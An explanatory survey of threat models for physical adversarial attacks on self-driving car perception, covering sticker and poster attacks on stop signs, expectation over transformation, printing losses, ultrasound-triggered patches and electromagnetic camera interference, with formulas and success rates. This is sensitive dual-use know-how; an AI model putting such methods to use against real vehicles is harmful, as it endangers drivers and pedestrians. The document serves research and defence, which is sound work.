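# Threat models for physical evasion attacks on self-driving car perception

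## What a threat model says, and how a self-driving car detects objects

A physical evasion attack on a self-driving car changes something in front of the car, or the light that reaches its sensors, so that the car fails to detect an object that is there. Researchers have studied such attacks since about 2017, most often with stop signs. In a typical example, a car approaches a junction with a stop sign in plain view. A person would read the sign correctly, though they might notice some odd stickers or a patch of coloured light. The car's camera records the sign too, but the detector, the trained model that finds and labels objects in the camera image, does not report it, so the rest of the car's software does not respond to it.

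Whether this scene is a realistic danger depends on details it leaves out, which security researchers set down in a threat model. A threat model states the attacker's goal, access (what they can touch or alter), position, knowledge of the car, and tools, as well as the system they attack. For the stop sign, the goal might be to make the car cross the stop line. The attacker might need a few minutes alone with the sign, or might never touch it and project light from across the road. They might know exactly which detector the car runs, or have to guess. The system might be one camera model on a laptop, or a whole car with other sensors and a person at the wheel. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Seeing isn't Believing* that motion matters too, because the distance and angle between car and sign change all the way to the junction. A pattern that fools the detector in only one or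 two video frames therefore achieves little.

*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) contains a short example of a complete threat model. The system is a car that drives from camera images and uses separate software for each stage of driving. The attacker attaches a static camouflage to their own vehicle to make the victim, the self-driving car under attack, brake for a lane change that is not happening. The attacker either has full knowledge of the victim's perception model or computes the camouflage on a surrogate, a model they can inspect, and relies on transfer, meaning that the attack also works on the model they cannot inspect. They know nothing about how the car tracks objects or plans its path. They do not inject false signals into the sensors or break into the software.

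Without a stated threat model, it is unclear what the claim that an attack "works" means. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, says that an attack success rate has meaning only under a defined threat model, and that readers cannot directly compare rates across different ones. One part of the threat model, the system attacked, was central to the early history of the subject. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), recount that a 2017 paper by Lu and colleagues dismissed the danger to object detection in self-driving cars. It had found that altered signs that fooled image classifiers, models that assign one label to a whole picture, did not fool detectors. In 2018, two papers demonstrated physical attacks that fooled detectors.

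Assumptions about bystanders can matter just as much. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) assumes a car that operates without human involvement, so its attacker can use a conspicuous patch (a computed pattern that misleads a model). *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), which concerns fake traffic signs, counts an attack only if people do not take the object for the real sign and would find it unremarkable in the street. A garish patch could therefore count as a successful attack under the first paper's assumptions but not the second's, even if the detector's output were the same.

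### From camera frame to brakes

Most of the driving software in this research runs in stages. A more recent survey, also titled *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), divides it into perception, which works out what is around the car; planning, which chooses a path and speed; and control, which issues the steering, throttle and braking commands. Each stage takes the previous stage's output as correct. An error at the camera can therefore affect braking, though several steps in between tend to prevent this.

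For each camera frame, the detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a label such as "stop sign" and a confidence score from 0 to 1. The software discards boxes that score below a set threshold. In Ultralytics' version of YOLO, a fast family of detectors common in attack research, the default threshold is 0.25. At that setting, an attacker could hide a stop sign by lowering its score from 0.9 to 0.2, but the same attack would fail at a threshold of 0.1. YOLO V3, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, produces one score for whether a box contains any object and separate scores for what the object is. The sign disappears from the output if either the first score or the "stop sign" score falls too low.

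The surviving boxes go to a tracker, which links detections across frames into a continuous record, or track, of each object. In the usual design, as described in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019), the tracker uses an object's past motion to predict its position in the next frame, then matches that prediction to the new box that overlaps it most. The tracker starts a track only after the object has been detected for several frames in a row, which filters out brief false alarms. It ends the track only after a longer run of misses, so brief gaps in detection don't interrupt it. The values Jia and colleagues take from earlier work are 6 frames to start a track and 60 to drop it, at 30 frames a second.

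These settings make the timing of an attack important. Once the car is tracking the stop sign, the detector has to miss the sign for two seconds before the track ends, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 28 metres in that time. No track begins unless the detector reports the sign six times in a row. Hiding a sign from the moment it comes into range is therefore a different task from making a tracked sign disappear. Real systems may add further protection. For example, the *Perception Component Reference Implementation Design* for Autoware, an open-source driving system, describes an interpolator that uses the tracker's output to fill in when the detector's output suddenly stops.

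The planner receives the tracked objects, along with predictions of where the moving ones will go, and decides whether to continue, slow down or stop. To stop in time at a stop sign, the car must start braking before a certain point. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, put the braking distance at around 15 metres for a car travelling at 30 mph (48 km/h). If the planner has a track of the sign when the car reaches that point, it orders a stop and the control software applies the brakes. A detection failure that begins 40 metres from the sign and ends at 20 metres may therefore have no effect on the drive.

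Many cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras. Lidar sends out infrared laser pulses and uses their reflections to build a three-dimensional cloud of points, which gives precise distances and shapes. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed. It works well in fog and rain but has a coarser resolution. Cameras remain the main source for interpreting a scene, including reading the lettering on signs. Sensor fusion software may merge the sensors' raw data before detection or compare their separate detections afterwards. Autoware also has a module that picks out lidar points belonging to any obstacle the car should avoid, moving or stationary. Another part of the system can therefore register an obstacle that the camera's detector misses.

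Some systems replace this chain with a single end-to-end network that turns sensor data directly into driving decisions. In 2022, Shen and colleagues described such networks as demonstrations and said that industry relied on separate modules. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in their later survey *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, describe an industry trend towards end-to-end networks. For a car that uses one, a threat model that covers only boxes and thresholds may leave out the output that matters, which is how the car drives.

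### Evasion and other kinds of attack

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies evasion as a deployment-stage attack. After training is over, the attacker alters an input so that the model gives a wrong output, without changing the model itself. In a physical attack, the attacker changes the scene that the camera records rather than editing the image file.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker acts earlier, tampering with the training data or the model's parameters so the finished model already contains the fault. Poisoning and evasion can look alike on the road. Khan and colleagues list attacks in which poisoned training data makes a lane detector fail whenever it processes an image of an ordinary traffic cone. Somebody still has to put a cone in the road, but the cone only triggers the fault. The attack also requires access to the training process, which is a much stronger assumption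 than access to a roadside.

Jamming or blinding a sensor deprives the car of usable data, for instance by flooding a lidar with intense laser light or electromagnetic interference. In a typical evasion attack, the sensor works properly and accurately records an altered scene. Software can check for a sensor that has stopped returning usable data more easily than for a sign the detector has missed in a well-exposed image. The two kinds of attack overlap, because light aimed into a camera lens can either add a misleading pattern or wash out the image. Shen and colleagues class such light as a sensor attack, separate from changes to the driving environment.

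Hacking the car's computers requires a different kind of access. The attacker in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) already has access to the car's system, knows the perception model completely, and can change data as it passes between sensors, models and controls. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of access. Physical access lets an attacker manipulate objects around the vehicle or interfere with exposed sensors, remote access lets them alter communicated data or signals, and privileged access lets them modify software, stored data and model parameters. A physical evasion attack needs only physical access, and often only to things outside the car. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues consider industry practice relatively mature against older threats such as false GPS signals and forged messages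 on a car's internal network, but think that relying on vision models creates a new class of weakness.

### Hiding, appearing and misclassification

Evasion attacks differ in the error they are meant to cause. A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object that is present, such as a parked car in the lane ahead. An appearing attack makes the detector report an object that is not there. These terms come from Zhao and colleagues, while *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) calls them "disappearance" and "creation" attacks.

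The fake signs in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack* are examples of appearing attacks, and they show how much the definition depends on human judgement. Of the people who looked at the paper's own designs, 21% took them for a normal sign. A rival design that included the word STOP also fooled detectors, but the paper excludes it because 68% of people identified it as a stop sign. When most people also read an object as a stop sign, the mistake is not specific to machines.

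In a misclassification attack, the detector finds the object but gives it the wrong label. NIST's example is a stop sign that a model labels as a speed limit sign. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023) describes a detector that drew the box in the right place but labelled the sign as something unrelated, such as a vase. Mislabelling a stop sign this way is about as bad as hiding it, because the car does not stop. A wrong label may matter far less on a parked car, since a car labelled as a truck still blocks the lane. Some attacks shift the box without changing the label. The camouflage in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* does this to make a vehicle seem to be moving into or out of the lane.

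The main risks of hiding attacks are collisions and broken traffic rules. Appearing attacks can stop a car in traffic or leave it stuck behind an obstacle that does not exist, an outcome that Shen and colleagues call mobility degradation.

### Knowledge and success

Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the system they attack. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the model's structure and its weights (the numbers set during training). A grey-box attacker knows part of this, and a black-box attacker knows none of the internals. White-box assumptions are strong, but according to NIST, the main reason to study them is that they test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker usually computes the attack on a surrogate model and relies on it also working on the target.

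Papers use these labels differently, so it is safer to compare attackers by what they have access to than by label. Shen and colleagues use "grey-box" for attackers who lack the model's weights, though some of these attackers can read its confidence scores. The "graybox" attacker in *Beyond Crash* (2026), who drives ahead of the victim with a screen mounted on the back of their own car, may have the model's weights but lacks the victim's live outputs and planned route. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* gives its "white-box" attacker access to one image model but not to the car's other sensor inputs, rules or controls, which by the strict definition is partial knowledge of the car.

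An attack's success can be measured at two levels. It succeeds at the component level when the detector errs in a frame, and researchers usually report the share of frames in which this happens. It succeeds at the system level when the vehicle behaves wrongly, for example by crossing the stop line or hitting a parked car. An attack with a high success rate at the component level can still fail at the system level. Wang and colleagues tested published stop sign attacks that fooled detectors in many frames and found that none made a simulated car run the sign.

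The consequences of a system-level failure also depend on who is driving. With driver assistance, levels 0 to 2 on the scale in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a person must watch the road throughout and can still brake for a sign that the car has missed. At level 3, the system drives but a person must be ready to take over on request, according to *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road safety regulator NHTSA. In driverless operation, levels 4 and 5, the system does all the driving and the people inside are passengers.

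## How physical attack assumptions differ from digital ones

Research on physical attacks grew out of work on digital attacks, in which the attacker edits an image file and passes it directly to a model. Most methods for computing a misleading pattern come from that work, as does the usual description of the changes as imperceptible to human eyes. Yan and Yin (2025) still use this description in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*. It is accurate for many digital attacks but rarely for physical attacks on road signs, because the two start from different threat models.

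### The digital problem

A camera frame, x, is a long list of numbers: three for each pixel (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255. The attacker looks for a second list of the same length, d, to add to it. To hide a stop sign, they need a d such that

s(x + d) < τ, with |dᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

Here s(x + d) is the detector's highest confidence score for a stop sign anywhere in the altered frame, and τ is the detector's reporting threshold. The change to the i-th number is dᵢ, and ε is the largest change allowed to any number. A common choice for ε is 8, about 3% of the full range. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023), a paper on defending image classifiers, uses that bound in its tests. A red value of 180 can then become anything from 172 to 188, a difference that few people would notice.

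The limit on how much a digital attack may change an image is a proxy for the requirement that the image look the same to a person. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) gives more general requirements that cover any sensor. The altered signal must change the system's decision, stay within a set distance of the original, and still be a signal that the sensor could have produced.

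The attacker finds d using the model's gradient, which measures how a small change to each number affects the output. The simplest method moves every number by the full ε in whichever direction increases the model's error. Stronger methods take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

A digital attacker is limited to small changes but is otherwise very powerful, because they can alter every pixel in the frame, including the sky, the trees and the other cars. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) illustrates why this matters with a single photograph. Small changes across the whole image made the detector miss a stop sign altogether. With small changes confined to the sign itself, the detector still drew a box there but labelled it a vase.

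In a digital attack, the attacker has the exact frame x and computes the perturbation d for it, with the sign at that size and in that light, so d need not work on any other image. The detector receives the exact pixel values the attacker sets. The attacker can also try as many versions as they like on a copy of the model and submit only one that works.

### Who could write to a car's camera image

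On the road, an attacker who alters the digital image would need to intercept frames between the camera and the detector. At 30 frames a second, they would have about 33 milliseconds to compute each new perturbation, and a 40-step method would have to run the model 40 times in that window. A universal perturbation, which works on many different images, would avoid the recomputation, but the attacker would still have to add it to every frame inside the car.

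*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* objects that the early digital work as a whole, when applied to a car, implicitly assumes that the attacker controls the camera's output. Modas and colleagues also distinguish physical attacks from "on-signal" attacks, which alter data after the sensor has captured it. They leave on-signal attacks to vehicle cybersecurity because these require complete access to the system. In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022; not the team behind the tracking study) assume an attacker who can alter a traffic sign but cannot reach the car's internal network, and so cannot inject a digitally altered image.

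People who might have such access include an intruder who has broken into the driving computer, a mechanic who has tampered with the camera or its wiring, and an insider at a supplier. Most of them would have easier ways to cause harm. Shen and colleagues describe attackers who modify messages between components by compromising parts of the Robot Operating System, the messaging software that Autoware and early versions of Baidu's Apollo driving system use. Someone in that position could delete the stop sign from the detector's list of objects without computing a pattern of 8-level changes that makes the detector miss it.

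The digital attack makes more sense if the intruder controls only the camera feed. But they could still remove the sign from the image or replay footage of an empty junction. Keeping each pixel change below 8 levels would help only if somebody might inspect the images, for example after a crash. This threat model is possible but narrow, and papers that use the pixel bound seldom argue for it. Shen and colleagues excluded work from their survey if it assumed digital changes without showing that they were feasible in driving. Of the attacks they included, only six (11.1%) needed internal access to the system, while 63.0% altered the surroundings and 27.8% interfered with a sensor from outside.

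Digital attacks are still useful as tests. They are easy to run and repeat, and Modas and colleagues note that researchers mostly use them to evaluate, understand and improve models. A detector that fails under an 8-level change has a real weakness, but finding out whether anyone can exploit it from the roadside takes a different experiment.

### The physical problem

An attacker outside the car controls only part of the scene, and only indirectly. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) lists several constraints on such attacks. Light, weather, and the camera's distance and angle all vary. The attacker can alter a sign but not its surroundings. The camera's sensor may not register very faint changes. Printers cannot produce every colour, and they reproduce even the printable ones with some error.

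The problem therefore takes a different form. Instead of a change to one image, the attacker looks for a patch p that works on average across many images:

minimise E[ s(t(p)) ] over all p in P, with t drawn from T.

P is the set of patches that the attacker could actually make, given the colours available and the space on the object. T is the range of conditions under which a camera might record the patch, and t is one combination of them, such as 12 metres away, 20 degrees to the side, under cloud and through a slightly blurred lens. t(p) is the image of patch p under those conditions. As before, s is the detector's highest confidence score for the target object in that image. E is the expectation, the average over all the conditions in T, weighted by their likelihood.

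*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced expectation over transformation, a method that optimizes an adversarial pattern for its average effect across different views. Nobody can compute that average over every possible view, so the method estimates it. At each step, the computer draws a few random conditions, simulates the image under each, and adjusts the pattern in the direction that most improves the attack on average. Over many steps, details that work from only one spot tend to cancel out, leaving features that work from many.

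A low average detection score does not guarantee that the attack succeeds in every frame. Suppose a patch brings the score down to 0.05 in three views and leaves it at 0.85 in a fourth. The average is 0.25, but a detector with a threshold of 0.25 still reports the sign in the fourth view. Lu, Sibai and Fabry found that minimising the mean score worked slightly better than minimising the highest score.

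An attack's physical robustness depends heavily on which transformations T includes. For their 3D-printed objects, Athalye and colleagues allowed any rotation, light from half to double the normal strength, errors of up to 30% in each colour channel, and random camera noise. The camera distance varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, a factor of 1.2, whereas a car's distance from a sign changes by a factor of ten as it approaches from 60 metres to 6. Eykholt and colleagues doubted that simulation alone would capture every physical effect, so they combined it with photographs of real signs at different distances and angles. They also penalised colours far from any that a printer can produce, and used a mask to confine the changes to chosen areas of the sign. For detectors, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* added changes in the sign's position and size within the frame, because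 a detector such as YOLO divides the image into a grid and a moving sign passes from one cell to another. In their 2022 paper, Jia and colleagues added blur and loss of resolution to imitate a camera on a moving car.

Athalye and colleagues' method offers no guarantee for conditions outside T, and they found that the more conditions a pattern has to survive, the larger the change it generally needs. The larger change is one reason physical attacks rarely keep to the pixel bound. Another, according to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), is that attacks on detectors need large changes for the camera to capture them, and these stand out on a sign with a plain, uniform face. *ShapeShifter* (2018), which attacked a detector with altered stop signs, calls its own patterns overt and says people would probably notice them. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial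 Example Research* (2018) likewise describes the altered stop signs of this period as far from subtle. Instead of keeping to a pixel bound, a physical attacker has to consider whether passers-by will notice the pattern and care about it.

An attack that uses expectation over transformation is not necessarily physical. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a widely used software library, lists the technique both for making patterns that keep working in the real world and for defeating defences that randomly alter the input. *Robust Feature Inference* uses it in an entirely digital test that keeps the 8-level bound. The table compares the usual forms of the physical and digital problems.

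| Assumption | Digital problem | Physical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the car | Write access to the camera data | None inside the car |
| What the attacker can change | Every pixel, including the background | The surface of an object, or the light on it |
| Limit on the change | A small bound per pixel, such as 8 of 255 levels | Available colours and space; the risk that people notice |
| Knowledge of the image | The exact frame | A range of likely views |
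| Disturbance on the way to the detector | None | Printing error, changing light, blur, camera noise |
| Retries | Unlimited, on the very image the detector will receive | Unlimited in simulation; slow and exposed at the roadside |
| Knowledge of the model | Often complete | Often complete, or a surrogate |
| Usual test of success | An error on one image | Errors across many frames of an approach |

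Of the assumptions compared here, only the attacker's knowledge of the model is nearly the same for physical and digital attacks. Eykholt and colleagues had full access to the classifiers they attacked, as digital attackers usually do, so a physical attack is not necessarily realistic in every respect.

A physical attacker cannot tailor changes to the exact frame or deliver them to the model undistorted, but can cover part of a sign in solid black and white, which an 8-level bound on digital changes forbids. Results for one kind of attack therefore do not carry over to the other. A detector that fails under tiny digital changes may work well on the road, and a model hardened against tiny changes may still fail when somebody puts a bold sticker on a sign. *ShapeShifter* raises doubt about whether adversarial training, a defence that trains a model on attacked images, would help against such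 large changes, but leaves the question open.

### What printing does to a digital patch

In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a digital patch's effect survives printing. They computed patches for five objects (a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant) against two detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, with the camera half a metre away. They inserted each patch into the image digitally, then printed it as a sticker, put it in the real scene and photographed it. They used an industrial printer that costs about $35,000, so cheap equipment does not explain the results.

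| Mean confidence score | No patch | Digital patch | Same patch, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

On average, the digital patches lowered the score by 0.31 and the printed ones by 0.07. The printed patches' effect is uncertain because scores can differ by nearly as much without a successful attack. For example, YOLOv3's score for the potted plant was 0.81 with no patch and 0.87 with the printed one.

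The digital patches were not strong. At a threshold of 0.25, they would have hidden only the cup, which YOLOv3 scored at 0.24. The plant scored 0.25, right at the threshold. The stop sign scored 0.82 and 0.86 with the digital patches, and 0.99 and 0.95 with the printed ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much printing weakens a patch's effect than of whether printed patches can hide objects.

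Biton and colleagues then looked for the cause by comparing three digital patches with their printed versions, as captured by a phone, a stereo camera and a dashboard camera. On average, 99.34% of the pixels differed, but this measure counts a change of one level the same as a change of 200. The largest difference at any pixel is more informative. It averaged 221 of 255 levels, so some colours came out almost completely wrong.

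Each camera photographed an unchanged laboratory scene four times, 30 seconds apart, under constant conditions. Between consecutive shots, 78.26% of the pixels changed. The largest change at any pixel averaged 74.67 levels and ranged from 33 with the phone to 125 with the dashboard camera.

With ε set to 8, a digital attacker may change a pixel's red value by at most 8 levels, for example from 180 to 188. Between two images of an unchanged room taken thirty seconds apart, the pixel that varies most may change by about 75 levels, from 180 to 105 or 255, which is more than nine times the digital attacker's limit.

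The 75-level figure is the change at the single worst pixel, so it does not mean that camera noise drowns out the attack. Biton and colleagues also report an average overall distance between shots of 8,264, calculated as the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. In a full-HD colour image, which has about 6.2 million numbers, that would be a typical change of about 3 levels per number, well inside the 8-level bound. Noise is also largely random, whereas an attacker's changes all push the score the same way. However, the test does rule out the assumption that the attacker knows the exact frame in advance. Even in a laboratory with a fixed camera, an attacker who computes d for one image will face a different image half a minute later.

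Biton and colleagues also generated the patches with the default settings in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, without tuning them for printing. The settings they list cover the learning rate, batch size, number of iterations and patch size. They mention no penalty for unprintable colours and no range of distances or lighting, and the library supplies expectation over transformation as a separate component. One of their two methods, Robust DPatch, comes from research on physical patches, but it did no better after printing. The results show what happens when an attacker ignores the physical problem, and are much weaker evidence about patches designed to survive printing.

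For this reason, the comparison does not fully support their conclusion that attackers must compute patches in the physical world to be sure of success. They do say they are not arguing against earlier work with printed patches. Their own method computes the patch with a projector and a camera pointed at the real object, so it belongs with the attacks that use projected light.

### The dispute of 2017 and 2018

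In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed digitally altered images, photographed them with a phone and found that many still fooled a classifier. They took the photographs roughly head-on, without varying the distance or angle.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, objected that a car's camera never views a sign from one fixed position. They altered photographs of stop signs with three standard digital methods, some aimed at the YOLO detector and some at a sign classifier. In two of the methods they allowed changes of up to 51 of 255 levels, far more than usual, to make the attack more likely to succeed. They then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, equivalent to a few metres from a full-size sign.

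One method altered the signs in many small steps computed against the detector. At 0.5 metres, YOLO found 29% of these signs, compared with 65% of the unaltered prints. At 1.5 metres the figures were 27% and 28%, so the attack had almost no effect. Another attack, computed against the classifier, had coarser features and worked better from further away. The detection rate relative to unaltered prints fell from 70% at 0.5 metres to 23% at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues concluded that each pattern works best at a particular distance and loses its effect at others.

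They also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards them with a camera on the windscreen. In one run, the detector misclassified an altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in the rest. They argued that a car taking a simple majority vote over recent frames would still stop.

The experiment had weaknesses. At 1.5 metres the detector missed 72% of the ordinary prints, which left little room for an attack to reduce detection further. Lu and colleagues also acknowledged that their method against the detector wasted effort on outputs unrelated to the stop sign. Most importantly, they computed each pattern for a single image, so the test could not show whether a pattern designed for many views would last longer. They raised that question themselves, and wrote that if such a pattern would not, these attacks might be a curiosity with little practical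 impact.

Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a plastic turtle with a pattern computed by expectation over transformation, to make a standard image classifier label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82, something else that was wrong in 16, and a turtle in 2. A baseball patterned to be classified as an espresso was labelled one in 59 of 100 photographs and recognised correctly in 10. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) later presented the method as the reply to researchers who had thought physical attacks infeasible. The experiment showed that one pattern can work from many angles, but it did not test a detector, a road sign or a long approach.

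Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on real stop signs to make a sign classifier read them as 45 mph speed limit signs. This worked in every laboratory photograph, at distances of 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) and angles of up to 60 degrees. When they filmed from a car driving towards the sign at up to 20 mph, starting about 250 feet (76 metres) away, the classifier made the intended mistake in 84.8% of the sampled frames. However, they cropped each image to the sign by hand before classifying it. In a later test with less careful cropping, the classifier made the intended mistake only 70% of the time, although it misread the sign in some way 90% of the time.

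In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the images and videos from the sticker experiment. Both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues argued that cropping each sign neatly removes most of the effect of distance and angle, because every sign then fills the frame in the same way. A detector has to find the sign first, and its boxes are never exact, so a pattern must also work when it is off-centre. The classifier had also used images of only 32 by 32 pixels, which may have made it easier to fool. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical attack on a detector, not that detectors were immune.

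Lu and colleagues presented their own attack in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (December 2017). They computed patterns from frames of several videos by minimising the detector's average score, much as in the physical problem above. Tiny changes were enough to fool the detector in a single image, but a pattern that worked across views needed large, obvious changes, and printing weakened even those. The comparison below is for Faster R-CNN, and its ordinary signs were smaller than the altered ones and stood near them.

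| Share of frames in which the detector found the sign | Altered digitally | Altered and printed | Ordinary sign nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | 1% | 65% | 58% |
| Pattern 2 | 9% | 43% | 48% |
| Pattern 3 (most extreme) | 3% | 37% | 74% |

All three patterns worked digitally, but only the most extreme one made a clear difference once printed. Attempts to confine the changes to a small area of the sign mostly failed.

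In 2018, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, by the group behind the sticker experiment, reported stronger results. Its attacks were computed for the wider range of positions and sizes. YOLO v2 missed a stop sign in 72.5% of outdoor video frames when a printed poster covered it, and in 63.5% when stickers covered part of it. Lu and colleagues had failed with attacks that covered only part of the sign. The poster also worked on Faster R-CNN, a detector it was not designed for, but the rate fell from 85.9% of frames indoors to 40.2% outdoors. The attacks were effective at up to 30 feet (about 9 metres), but a car travelling at 30 mph would have to start braking before it came that close to stop at the sign.

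Shen and colleagues conclude that later work overturned the July 2017 paper, which is fair to its title but less so to its experiments. Nobody has shown that small changes computed for a single image can keep a sign hidden throughout a car's approach, and the attacks that succeeded in 2018 used large, visible patterns and a different method. The 2017 paper's mistake was to generalize from weak single-image attacks to all physical attacks.

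Later tests covered more of the approach. In 2022, Jia and colleagues filmed more than 1,000 clips outdoors, from up to 30 metres away and up to 60 degrees to either side, in sunshine, under cloud and at night. Their patterns worked against YOLO v5, a newer detector, across these conditions.

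## Access to the object, the vehicle and the detection model

The stop sign attacks that worked in 2018 relied on two kinds of access. Somebody had to fix a poster or stickers to the sign, and the researchers who computed the patterns had a full copy of the detector they were attacking. An attacker may have either kind of access without the other. A vandal, for example, can put stickers on a sign without knowing anything about the software in passing cars.

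In order of increasing physical access, an attacker may be near the road, touch the target object, place a device close to the victim vehicle, or touch the vehicle's own sensors. The closer the attacker gets to the car, the less the attack resembles ordinary evasion, in which the sensors work properly and record an altered scene.

### Near the road

An attacker at the roadside may not need to touch the target object or the car. Such an attacker can use projectors, infrared light or ordinary objects. Shen and colleagues describe an attack in which a drone holds a board at a particular point so that a car's lidar detector fails to detect the vehicle in front correctly. The attacker doesn't have to touch either vehicle, but must get the board to the right place at the right time.

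This is clearly an evasion attack, because the lidar works normally and measures a real board. However, the attacker has little access to the vehicles and needs more access to the software to compensate. Shen and colleagues list the attack among those that require the detector's confidence scores, which an attacker at the roadside cannot see.

### Touching the target object

Eykholt and colleagues justify the threat model for their sticker attack by arguing that an attacker might have no control over a car's systems but could still alter the objects the car relies on. Their attacker has to reach the sign, and the stickers have to stay there, so Eykholt and colleagues shaped them to look like graffiti, which is common on road signs and which most people ignore.

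The sticker attack is also ordinary evasion. It demands little physically but requires much more knowledge of the model. Eykholt and colleagues built both of the classifiers they attacked, so they had all the weights from the start. One classifier distinguished only 17 kinds of American sign and was right 91% of the time on ordinary test images. Against the other, which they trained on German signs, the stickers succeeded in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the frames filmed from a moving car. These results show what a few stickers can do to a small classifier that the attacker knows completely, and they may not carry over to a carmaker's detector.

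Stickers also affect more than one car. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), which studies tampering with camera lenses, points out that a change to the scene affects any vehicle whose camera passes through it. That may suit an attacker who wants general disruption, but it gives more people and cars a chance to detect the pattern.

### A device near the victim vehicle

In *TPatch*, Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2024) tried to make a patch that would affect only one chosen car. They were concerned that test cars with new defences might discover an ordinary patch before the intended victim arrived. Their patch hides a sign only while a sound is disturbing the victim's camera.

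The sound works through image stabilisation. Stabilised cameras contain motion sensors that measure shaking so that the camera can compensate for it. Ultrasound at certain frequencies makes these sensors give false readings, and the camera then corrects for a movement that never happened, which blurs the image in a particular direction. Zhu and colleagues computed a pattern that misleads the detector when the image has this blur but not otherwise. The core of the calculation for a hiding attack is:

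minimise E[ −log(1 − s_blurred) − λ log(s_clear) ].

Here s_blurred and s_clear are the detector's scores for the stop sign with and without the blur, and λ sets the balance between the two aims. As in the general physical problem, E is an average over many views. The term with s_blurred penalises any pattern that leaves the sign detectable under blur. It is about 2.3 if the score stays at 0.9 and about 0.1 if the score falls to 0.1. The term with s_clear penalises any pattern that hides the sign when there is no sound.

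The attacker has to put the patch on the sign, know a detection model similar to the victim's, obtain a camera of the same type as the victim's to measure how it responds to sound, and have a sound source within range. Zhu and colleagues tried a sound source fixed to the victim vehicle next to the camera, one in a car following a metre behind, and one at the roadside. In most of their tests, a small experimental vehicle with a phone camera on the front drove towards a stop sign at 5 km/h. They reported results for the best stretch of 150 consecutive frames, or about five seconds. The detector missed the sign in 100% of those frames with the source on the vehicle, 96% with the following car and 93.3% with the roadside source. Blur without a patch hid the sign in 3.3%.

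These rates come from very favourable conditions. At 5 km/h, a car covers about 7 metres in five seconds. The roadside source worked fully at up to 6 metres and began to fail at 7, so a car passing it at 50 km/h would be in range for less than a second. A typical tracker drops a sign only after about two seconds of missed detections. A following car could stay in range for longer, but keeping a metre behind another vehicle is plausible only in slow traffic. Attaching the source to the victim's car removes the range problem, but the attacker then has to touch the car, for example during maintenance. Zhu and colleagues limited their tests to 15 km/h for safety, used phone cameras with stabilisation, and measured only what the detector missed, not how a car would respond.

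*TPatch* combines a change to the scene, the patch, with an attack on a sensor. The patch has no effect until sound corrupts a motion sensor. The whole attack still counts as evasion under NIST's definition, because the attacker alters the model's input but not the model.

Electromagnetic interference is less like ordinary evasion. *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (Liao, Yan et al., 2025) bases its threat model on earlier experiments showing that an attacker could place a device as small as a credit card near a car's camera and trigger it while the car was running. The camera sends its image to the computer row by row. Interference makes some rows go missing, and the software then assigns the wrong colours to the rows that follow, leaving coloured strips across the picture.

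Such attacks are expensive to stage, so Liao and colleagues simulated the strips. They compared their simulation with 100 photographs that other researchers had retaken under real interference at three strengths, and found no statistically significant difference in how far detection accuracy fell. This supports the simulation but does not prove it equivalent to real interference. They then added simulated strips to 10,000 images from a public collection of driving footage and tested three models. Detection accuracy for vehicles fell by 8% to 22% with mild interference (one to six strips), depending on the weather, time of day and type of road. With severe interference (13 to 20 strips), it fell by 56% to 71%. Accuracy fell most in motorway scenes at every strength.

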